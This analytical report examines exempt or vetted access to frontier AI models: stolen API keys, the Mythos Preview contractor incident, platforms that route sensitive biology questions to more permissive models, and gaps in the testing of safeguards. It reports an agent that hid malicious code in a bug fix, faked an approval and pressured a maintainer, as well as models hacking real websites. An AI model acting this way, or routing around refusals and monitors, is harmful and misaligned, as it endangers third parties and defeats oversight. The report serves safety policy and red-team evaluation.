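Expiry dates deal with forgotten exemptions. If the flag on the feedback platforms had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times during the gap. That would have helped only if the renewal notice listed every safeguard the flag turned off, because someone who thought the flag only marked internal traffic would have approved it each time. Anthropic limits API keys to seven days but states no expiry date for the approval itself, although it can review or withdraw access at any time.

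An exemption that expires can also cut off a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack. Providers can reduce that risk by warning customers in advance and allowing a short emergency extension. Returning to standard safeguards when nobody renews the exemption is still the safer default.

OpenAI makes the most use of switches that apply to a single request. After an administrator enables Daybreak, users of many products must still turn it on for each request. In the Codex app, the switch is off by default. Some older models behave differently on products that have no switch.

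A thief with a working API key can also turn on the switch, because it is just a setting in the request. But if an agent reads a malicious web page while the switch is off, standard safeguards still apply, so the attacker can't use the customer's exemption. The switch also makes monitoring easier. If a security team sends 100,000 requests a month and needs fewer refusals for 2,000 of them, the provider can examine those 2,000 closely, whereas a permanent exemption would leave it with all 100,000 to examine. These benefits depend on people using the switch as OpenAI intends. Software that turns it on automatically for every request would recreate a permanent exemption, and the provider should treat an account whose switch is always on as having one.

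## Who has abused privileged access so far, and how?

Most of the documented abuse involves people who stole or borrowed a customer's access, and much of that access carried no special privileges. In the clearest abuse of a privileged position, which Anthropic learned of in April 2026, contractors used its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model without biological classifiers. Scientists have also accessed Claude through a platform with zero data retention. Anthropic's published cyber and biology cases include no customer who passed its vetting for looser safeguards and then misused that access, but such a customer would be hard to catch.

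### Stolen keys

Stolen keys are the best-documented route. In three of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers ran Claude on API keys they had taken from other companies:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks. They attacked other organisations with it and broke into a French retail chain.
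- A Russian-speaking group got keys from an AI company's automated testing system, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days.
- A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power that someone else pays for, and avoid being identified because the activity appears under the owner's name. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

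Anthropic doesn't say that any of these keys belonged to an exempt account. The thieves probably faced the same refusals and classifiers as other users, so the cases are better evidence about theft than about exemptions. The Russian-speaking group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic has also seen groups seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

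The cases also provide some of the few real figures for how long a thief can use stolen access. Those figures, three weeks and a month, are both shorter than the roughly 38 days that thieves needed in the earlier invented example to have more total time than a successful liar. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they may not be typical. A key that expired after seven days would have interrupted the three-week campaign early, unless the thieves could still get into the victim's systems and take the replacement.

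According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across activity, and might have missed them if the customers had had zero data retention.

In 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139, which had collected Azure credentials that customers had exposed in public sources. The group altered what the AI services would do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft won a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and in February it named four alleged members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group was probably using ordinary accounts with filters on, not accounts approved to turn them off, since it had to alter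 the services after getting in.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they guessed the model's location from the way Anthropic named earlier models, which they knew from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The guess would probably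 have been useless without the contractor's access.

Anthropic told reporters it had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems or that the access went beyond the vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the incident as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model.

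The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would have found nothing. The useful warning sign was someone at a vendor using a model outside their assigned work, which a provider can detect by comparing account records with a list of who should have access to each model.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, called a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). His claim is plausible because if 3,000 people had access and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but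 he inferred this from how easily the model leaked and gave no direct evidence.

### Was the contractors' API key the same incident?

Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that contractors had used Mythos Preview without authorisation. The Next Web has the fullest public summary, which the table compares with the accounts from April.

| | April accounts | August Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
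| Who | A private online group that included a contractor's employee | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How they got in | The employee's credentials and a guess at the model's location | A flaw that let them obtain an API key |
| How long | From April 7 until at least April 21 | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two |
| How it ended | Anthropic revoked the access by April 28 | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it |
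| Known use | Simple tasks such as building websites | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin by California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, dates the end of the access to April and puts the number of intruders at three.

The two accounts probably describe the same incident, although neither The Next Web's August article nor thezvi connects them. Both involve Mythos Preview and a vendor's workers in April 2026. The 14 days between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's article also match the two weeks in the Risk Report. Anthropic learned of the API key from an outside tip, which could have been a reporter's question.

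Some details are hard to reconcile. The press described a group that included outsiders, while the Risk Report described only contractors. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, but Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Both could be true if Anthropic learned of the access at about the time the article appeared. Another possible explanation is that two groups used the same flaw.

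Whether the two incidents are the same affects how serious the April one was. The contractors' route to Mythos Preview had no blocking classifiers for biology. If the incidents are the same, people in an online forum had a restricted model without one of its main safeguards, and the April coverage didn't mention that the safeguard was missing. If they are separate, Mythos Preview leaked through vendors twice in its first few weeks.

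The contractors are the closest documented case of an approved company's workers misusing privileged access. Anthropic reviewed the logs only after the tip, and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons, and would worry more about distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

### A research platform that used zero data retention

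The clearest misuse of a data-retention privilege was in biology. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute.

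Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States to get around the regional block, and used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its users wrote.

Anthropic seems to have learned much of this because the platform's developers were less careful than its users. The developers used Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. Claude wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. The developers had presented this routing to Claude as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

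Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through what Anthropic calls "ZDR partners". Anthropic does not name these partners or say whether they knew who the users were, so they could be complicit or honest companies with poor control over their customers.

Anthropic reports that the real-time classifier blocked all the exchanges associated with the original requests. Because of zero retention, there was no record of anything else the scientists asked. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends alerts to the customer, so it would help only if the partner was honest.

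### Scientists with plausible reasons

Anthropic describes four other biology cases. It does not accuse any of the scientists of intending harm.

One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help identify a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Because classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. These models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The researcher did not need an exemption, because weaker models with fewer safeguards were available to everyone.

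In another case, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for a project on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, evade the immune system. The project's stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier allowed the request. Two more researchers redesigned toxins and venom peptides, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of that work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons.

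Anthropic banned these two users' accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it did not need to determine what they wanted. If a scientist at an approved institution in a supported country did the same work, Anthropic would have to judge the research itself.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted-user programmes. Such programmes would help because reviewers can consider facts that a classifier doesn't have, such as a military institute's role in a civilian project. They would also exclude most of the people in these cases, who hid behind resellers, anonymous accounts or foreign servers.

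Vetting can miss applicants who don't know they are working on weapons. Anthropic gives the historical example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position could answer every question on an application honestly, so reviewers would also have to investigate the institution and its funders.

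Dangerous cases are also rare compared with legitimate ones. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### False identities and front companies

People lied in Anthropic's cyber, biology and distillation cases, but none of them is known to have obtained a vetted exemption that way. But attackers already have most of what they would need to try.

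Some abusers set up businesses. Anthropic found, for example, that the Chinese AI company MiniMax had used a shell company with no obvious links to it to build a service that resold access to models. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic suspects that MiniMax used it to collect conversations to train its own models. A check of the shell company's registration might have found nothing wrong.

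Attackers can also pass identity checks. The Russian-speaking group that wanted an unreleased Claude model automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing real identity checks, then took over the verified sessions. Anthropic doesn't report that the group tried either method on an AI company's access programme, but both threaten any programme that relies on a one-time identity check.

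Some criminals have real professional records. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Two people involved in a separate espionage operation run from China were university students, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The group's research into flaws in security products would have looked much like a legitimate researcher's work.

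This is a problem for programmes that accept evidence of skill, such as the CVE credit that Anthropic accepts from cybersecurity firms. A bounty or credit is evidence that someone can find flaws and has reported at least one, but it doesn't show what else they do with the flaws they find.

### Why approved customers may be missing from the record

Misuse by approved customers with looser safeguards would most likely appear in the cyber or biology cases, since those are the subjects on which providers grant exemptions. Anthropic describes no such misuse in those cases, nor any misuse of a fine-tuned copy of Claude. The lack of fine-tuning cases means little, because customers have been able to fine-tune few Claude models.

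The programmes are also new. OpenAI's 2025 threat reports could not have included misuse of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, two months before it introduced its three cyber tiers and made Mythos much easier to get.

Attackers may not yet have needed exemptions from safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading US models, gave up on Claude Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. An attacker who can do the same has little reason to apply for an exemption. Accounts with exemptions will become more attractive if providers retire their older models or protect them better.

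Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is somewhat reassuring, but the contractors used Mythos Preview during the period the statement covers, so Anthropic apparently counted their use as unauthorised but not malicious. More importantly, it found out about them from an outsider.

The people best placed to notice an approved customer's misuse may have reasons not to report it. A provider may not want to admit that its vetting failed, just as a company may not want to report its own employee. Anthropic publishes embarrassing failures, including this one, but describes its threat cases as the most notable and novel, not a full list.

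Governments don't necessarily provide the missing information. Cal-CSIC's bulletin directs readers to a state channel for reporting frontier AI safety incidents, but cites press reports for its count of the people who accessed Mythos. Any report that Anthropic filed with the state may be confidential.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider notices 30% of the approved customers who seriously misuse their access, and that half of those cases become public. Each case then has a 15% chance of becoming known. The chance that the public had heard of no cases would be 61% if there had been three, about 20% if there had been ten, and less than 1% if there had been 30. The lack of a public case is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse by approved customers, but weak evidence against a few serious cases, which would be enough to matter for biological weapons.

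## How well have safeguards for privileged customers been tested?

Public evidence suggests that developers have tested safeguards for privileged customers much less than those for ordinary users. Hundreds of people have tried to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and the company published how many succeeded and how long they took. Developers have also published some tests of the models privileged customers use, which mostly measure how capable the models are and how often they refuse. But there seems to be no published test of whether a malicious person could win approval, use a stolen account or go unnoticed after getting in.

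### The evidence for ordinary users

The best-documented test is the public challenge in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report. Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four passed all eight, after about 50 hours on average. Each new question took work even for people with a good method. Those who had answered seven needed at least three more hours for the last one. On the sixth, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on their answers, which a real attacker wouldn't get.

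Anthropic had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version. In more than 3,000 combined hours, none found a universal jailbreak that produced answers roughly as detailed as an unprotected model's.

In Anthropic's automated tests before release, the classifiers it planned to use blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts to ask harmful biology questions using known jailbreak methods. The classifiers blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public test sets, but Anthropic expected these lower rates because the sets leave out the most dangerous questions.

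Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of a collection of about 16,000 attack prompts. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. However, the new classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of one set of harmless science questions, up from 17.9%.

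Testing continued after release. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, more than 100 people a month took part in its bug bounty, which paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. It also admitted that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones testers reported privately.

There is similar evidence in cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage defence for Claude Fable 5. A probe checks the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier makes the final decision on anything the probe flags. Anthropic concluded that breaking this defence was extremely difficult but not impossible. Someone later reported a way around it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the technique exposed only routine defensive work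 that other models could also do, but the company still trained a new classifier to block it.

Outsiders can see how hard people tried to get past the safeguards, how often they succeeded and what Anthropic did next, although none of this proves that the safeguards are strong enough.

### Exemptions have controls but no results

The 2025 report has no such figures for exempt accounts. To judge over time whether its access controls were sufficient, Anthropic said it would watch for reports of leaked credentials, especially from exempt organisations, and it described the same method in February. Leaked credentials are only one of the ways someone could abuse an exemption.

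Safeguards can therefore show good results for ordinary users while a serious gap remains elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it would treat any outage of its output classifiers as somewhat like a public universal jailbreak, but worse, and that it expected outages to be rare. In February it reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak in more than six months. By then, the classifiers had been off on its contractors' platforms for about nine months.

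### What the published tests of privileged models measure

Developers publish much more about what privileged models can do than about who might misuse them. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic covers both in one system card, its public report on a model's abilities and risks. In that card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic later reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in the Mythos 5.1 card.

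These results make the controls on vetted access more important, but they don't measure those controls. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5's cyber safeguards are very hard to break doesn't apply to Mythos 5 where Anthropic has lifted them. Many organisations already had this kind of access before the programme opened more widely in the autumn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Project Glasswing had about 50 organisations when the expansion began, and SC Media puts the number joining at 150.

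OpenAI's evidence is similar. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for the general release of all three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI treats as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology. For its vetted tiers, OpenAI published the compliance rates described earlier, which are useful for measuring what approval changes.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". The article also reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at an open-ended task of finding flaws and writing reports on them. OpenAI tested how useful the model was to defenders and published an unflattering result, and it could also test its customer vetting and publish the results.

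The most relevant published test is of Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic lightly retrained to refuse less in classified government work. Anthropic's February report describes an automated audit in which another AI model probed Claude Gov's behaviour. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse. In some cases it cooperated with kinds of requests for which Anthropic hadn't meant to loosen restrictions.

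Anthropic didn't consider this finding very relevant to the threat it was discussing, sabotage by the model itself. That is reasonable, but the finding matters a great deal for misuse because it is direct evidence that loosening refusals for one purpose can loosen them for others. Anthropic gave no figures for the size of the effect and redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual property.

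Anthropic also tested a version of one of its Opus models that refuses far less often and is used mainly for safety testing. That version refused almost nothing, and rarely refused even when instructed to. An organisation that receives such a model therefore can't rely on written instructions to the model to keep its staff within limits.

Anthropic and OpenAI check individual fine-tuned models before customers can use them, but they don't publish how many fail or how many dangerous ones the checks miss. Almost all of the public numbers come from academic research, such as the cipher benchmark CIFR.

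There is even less evidence for other arrangements. In April, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, but the report isn't public. Anthropic also hasn't published results from its classifier tests across cloud platforms.

### The missing counts

Anthropic has disclosed roughly how many people hold biological exemptions. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it approves or rejects for vetted access, or how often it withdraws that access.

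Anthropic does publish detailed counts for other kinds of enforcement. It says it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and it separates those found by matching known images from those found by a classifier. Similar counts for exemptions would not help an attacker if the totals were large enough.

Some counts would be easy to misread. A year without revoked exemptions could mean that customers behaved well or that nobody was monitoring them, and a high rejection rate could reflect careful reviewers or a confusing application form. It would help to know the reasons for each decision and how many approved accounts had their activity reviewed.

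### Which tiers have public evidence

The table separates tests of a model's behaviour from tests of access controls, such as vetting and monitoring. "Unpublished" means the company says it does the work but gives no results.

| Privileged group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted cyber customers | Model tested and published; no public evidence on access controls | Model tested and published; no public evidence on access controls | No public evidence |
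| Biology exemptions | Unprotected model tested and published; no public evidence on access controls | No public evidence | No known programme |
| Government users | Claude Gov tested and partly published; no public evidence on access controls | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Fine-tuned copies | Tested but unpublished | Tested but unpublished | No public evidence |
| Zero data retention accounts | Studied but unpublished | No public evidence | No public evidence |
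| Models on other companies' clouds | Tested but unpublished | No public evidence | Google uses its own cloud |
| Contractors | Past gap reviewed and published | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The Google column is the least certain because it is based on Google's safety framework and customer documentation, which explain access and logging rules. Google DeepMind's model cards could contain tests that change some of these entries.

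The table may also be unfair to Anthropic in one respect. The company's best-documented failure, the contractors' gap, is public because Anthropic chose to disclose it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem, and no rival has published anything comparable. An empty cell could mean that a company has no problem, hasn't looked for one, or has found one and not disclosed it.

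### Testing the people who watch insiders

The closest thing to a published test of monitoring involves Anthropic's own staff, who are also privileged users. Anthropic runs AI monitors over much of its internal traffic, mainly to catch misbehaving models. A second stage filters out false alarms, and people review about 50 cases a week.

According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the second stage of monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true problems. If a first stage caught 90% of dangerous sessions and the second discarded 60% of those, only 36% of all dangerous sessions would reach a person. A company that published only the 90% figure would make its monitoring look much better than it is.

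rud.is reports that Anthropic also let a staff member from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring, and that the tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. thezvi points out that this is less comforting than it sounds, since it means Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

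This is a good template for testing the safeguards for exempt customers because it gave an outsider time and access, and Anthropic published some of the results. The results don't carry over to those customers, though, because a monitor designed to detect an AI model deceiving its user may not detect a scientist asking a cooperative model for harmful help.

### Outside checks

Government institutes have had the most access to privileged versions. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced in April that the company had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards. The announcement contains no results and no commitment to publish any. OpenAI has since introduced two newer cyber models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, so findings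 about GPT-5.4-Cyber would only partly apply to the models customers use now.

AISI did publish results from a different test in August. According to rud.is, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access turned on. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

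That version of GPT-5.6 Sol is close to what Daybreak Blue customers receive. The figures don't show which model is more dangerous, because rud.is doesn't give the number of runs for each.

In the most serious case, an agent trying to complete the challenge picked the wrong target. It hid malicious code inside a real bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) says the agent used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

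The test is strong evidence that an honest customer with reduced safeguards could cause harm by accident. It provides little evidence about dishonest customers, because nobody tried to get the access under false pretences or hide how they used it. Anthropic says it responded to its own testing incidents by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. This is another control that depends on partners keeping their commitments.

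The institutes are good at finding weaknesses when developers let them test. thezvi reads the August Risk Report as showing that AISI finds new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other channels do. Anthropic has worked with both institutes on its safeguards for some time and credits them with expertise in national security and intelligence that AI companies lack. That expertise would be at least as useful for testing a vetting process, where the likely attackers include people with false identities and foreign backing.

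Bug bounties reach more people, but their rules mostly exclude privileged access. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may use their free accounts only to attack eight set questions that the classifiers should block. Anthropic says a separate programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, the public model. Neither programme has an obvious way to claim a reward for showing that a fake company could get an exemption. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists a bounty for security vulnerabilities, which might cover a flaw that exposes API keys.

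METR's review of the February Risk Report shows that a closer outside check can find problems in a company's evidence. METR looked only at the section on whether AI could automate research, where Anthropic had rated the risk very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of 16 employees, and it reported that none of them thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

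Nobody has published a similar review of the passage on exemptions, which would be a good candidate because it is short, reports no tests and is partly redacted. METR worked with some non-public material, so a reviewer could presumably compare the redacted vetting criteria with a sample of real decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such reviews and must approve the reviewers.

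Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report, with access to internal messages and documents. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but the review was not independent because Anthropic makes the model.

Safety indexes are of limited help. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, has graded whole companies on broad areas such as risk assessment and governance, so a company could earn a decent grade for its public safeguards while leaving an exempt tier untested.

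### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would have people attack each way of getting privileged access, as the public challenge did with the classifier. It could start with vetting, by having outsiders submit false applications without telling the reviewers. Some could apply through a new shell company, and others through a real company with an invented purpose. The test should also include honest applicants, because a process that rejects everyone would catch every false application.

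The results could be expressed in the same units as the jailbreak results. If each application takes h hours to prepare and reviewers approve a share p of the false ones, then

average effort per approval = h / p

If an application takes five hours and succeeds one time in ten, an attacker would spend an average of 50 hours per approval, the same as the average in the public challenge. Counting hours this way would give Anthropic the common measure that its old equivalent-assurance rule lacked. But an approval and a jailbreak aren't equally valuable to an attacker, because Anthropic can retrain a classifier within days of learning about a jailbreak, while an approved account may keep working for months.

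Such a test needs a fair number of applications. If reviewers rejected ten false applications out of ten, the true approval rate for such applications could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to about 10% would take 29 rejections in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Submitting 299 applications is realistic for a tier that reviews many applicants quickly, such as Defense Access, but not for one like Specialized Access, where even a few dozen fake power-grid specialists would look odd.

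Simulated credential theft would test a different set of controls. With a customer's permission, testers could take a working key or login and use it in three ways:

- They could offer the key on a criminal market, to see whether the provider's threat intelligence contractors find it.
- They could use it quietly from an unfamiliar location, to see whether address limits or login checks stop them.
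- They could use it from a computer inside the customer's own network, where only monitoring of the account's behaviour is likely to help.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to protect its model weights by planting fake weights to catch intruders and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks by insiders. Planted keys would apply the idea behind the fake weights to exempt accounts.

The third measurement is how long an exempt account can be abused before anyone notices. Providers tend to report how quickly they act after finding out, which can be misleading. For example, if the route that gave contractors an API key was open for three weeks, Anthropic's 90-minute response was about 0.3% of that time.

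Slow discovery also occurred in another case. thezvi notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

To measure detection time, testers could run a scripted project on an approved account for several weeks, mixing normal work with requests that drift away from the account's stated purpose. The most useful result would be the number of harmful answers the account received before someone intervened, since a fast attacker could do a lot in a day. Running the same script on accounts with and without zero data retention would show how much stored records help detection. Biology testers would need to substitute a harmless subject for the dangerous one and set the monitors to treat it as forbidden, so that the test didn't produce weapons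 instructions.

The last check is whether an exemption removes only the safeguards it is meant to remove. Claude Gov shows that an exemption may remove more. Outsiders also don't always describe these exemptions accurately. The Hacker News (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets professionals work "without the cyber safeguards", but Anthropic's current terms keep several prohibitions in every tier.

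Testers could send the same prompts through an exempt account and an ordinary one, then compare the answers by subject. A cyber exemption should increase how often the model answers penetration-testing requests without changing how often it answers biology requests. Testers would need roughly 800 prompts per account to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance with dangerous biology requests from 1% to 3%. They should also check that the provider still records classifier flags for the exempt account.

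Providers could publish most of these results without helping attackers. Attackers can't tell from an approval rate for false applications which story fooled the reviewers, or from a median detection time how the provider caught an account. Anthropic already publishes how many people got past its classifiers without publishing the prompts they used.

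## Is reduced filtering for vetted customers worth the risk?

Reduced filtering is probably worth the risk for most defensive cybersecurity work, because attackers can already download models that refuse very little and are only months behind the best closed ones. It is less clear whether it's worth the risk for the newest hacking models and for biology, where an exempt account may give an attacker something that isn't available elsewhere.

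### What refusals cost defenders and biologists

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 logged events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

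*The safety penalty*, an essay from Talos, the security research group at networking company Cisco, argues that such refusals slow defenders down but not attackers. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, arguing that safeguards can't stop attackers who control open-weight models, so defenders need AI with offensive skills too.

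Hugging Face did not conclude that commercial providers should drop their safeguards. Vetted access is a compromise that keeps the filter for unknown users and loosens it for known defenders. OpenAI defended this approach in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), arguing that risk depends on the user as well as the model.

A model can't tell defenders from attackers by what they type. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live networks in a US competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being authorised, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the others, possibly because attackers often make the same claim in jailbreaks. Vetting lets someone check the claim outside the conversation.

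Biologists have a similar complaint, and OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

An exemption helps in an emergency only if the customer already has it. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days, but the intruders at Hugging Face spread through several of its computer clusters over one weekend. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme afterwards.

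### What providers gain from knowing their customers

A provider can monitor a named customer, cut it off and sue it. Carter and Butchello (2026) make this argument for biology in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, and see controlled access as a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. By contrast, no provider can see an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home, as a source in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Lawsuits do little against criminals who use false names, so this argument is strongest for customers who were already unlikely to attack anyone.

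Exemptions may also reduce jailbreaking by people with honest reasons. Suppose a provider sees 1,000 attempts a month to get past its cyber safeguards, 900 from professionals and 100 from criminals. About 10% of the attempts it investigates would be criminal. If approved access eliminated 600 of the professionals' attempts, that share would rise to 25%, and fewer people would be developing and sharing jailbreaks that criminals could copy.

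Nobody appears to have measured this effect. In a related finding, Campbell and colleagues rewrote requests that mentioned authorisation to leave it out, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A defender who notices this learns to hide the purpose of the work, which makes honest users harder to tell from attackers. An approved account removes much of the reason to hide it.

However, professionals have an easier alternative to jailbreaking. Cisco Talos suggests software that detects a refusal and sends the request to a less restricted model that the security team controls. As open-weight models improve, more professionals will probably do this, and exemptions will prevent fewer jailbreaks.

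Exemptions can also make it easier to keep strict filters for everyone else. A Reuters report by Soni and Singh, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, notes that in July Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model. If professionals had no way around such a filter, they would press the company to loosen it for all users, including criminals. But a stricter public filter hurts people who need an exemption and can't get one.

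### Objections to exempting trusted customers

Critics object that exemptions create a short list of valuable targets. Providers sometimes publish part of that list. For example, OpenAI has named U.S. Bank and the security company Zscaler as participants in its programme, so an attacker knows whose staff to trick. Supporters reply that large companies usually have good security, and that a provider can watch a few hundred accounts more closely than millions. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker could still get access through one careless employee.

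Open-weight models may reduce the demand for stolen accounts. An analyst told Axios that hackers who used to buy stolen API keys and jailbreak prompts can now build similar tools with GLM-5.2. Attackers who still want an exempt account would then tend to be those who need a stronger model than they can download, and they are probably more dangerous.

Another objection is that vetting can't reveal a customer's intent. Classifiers can't either, but vetting adds facts that are missing from the conversation. It works better as an additional check than as a replacement for other safeguards.

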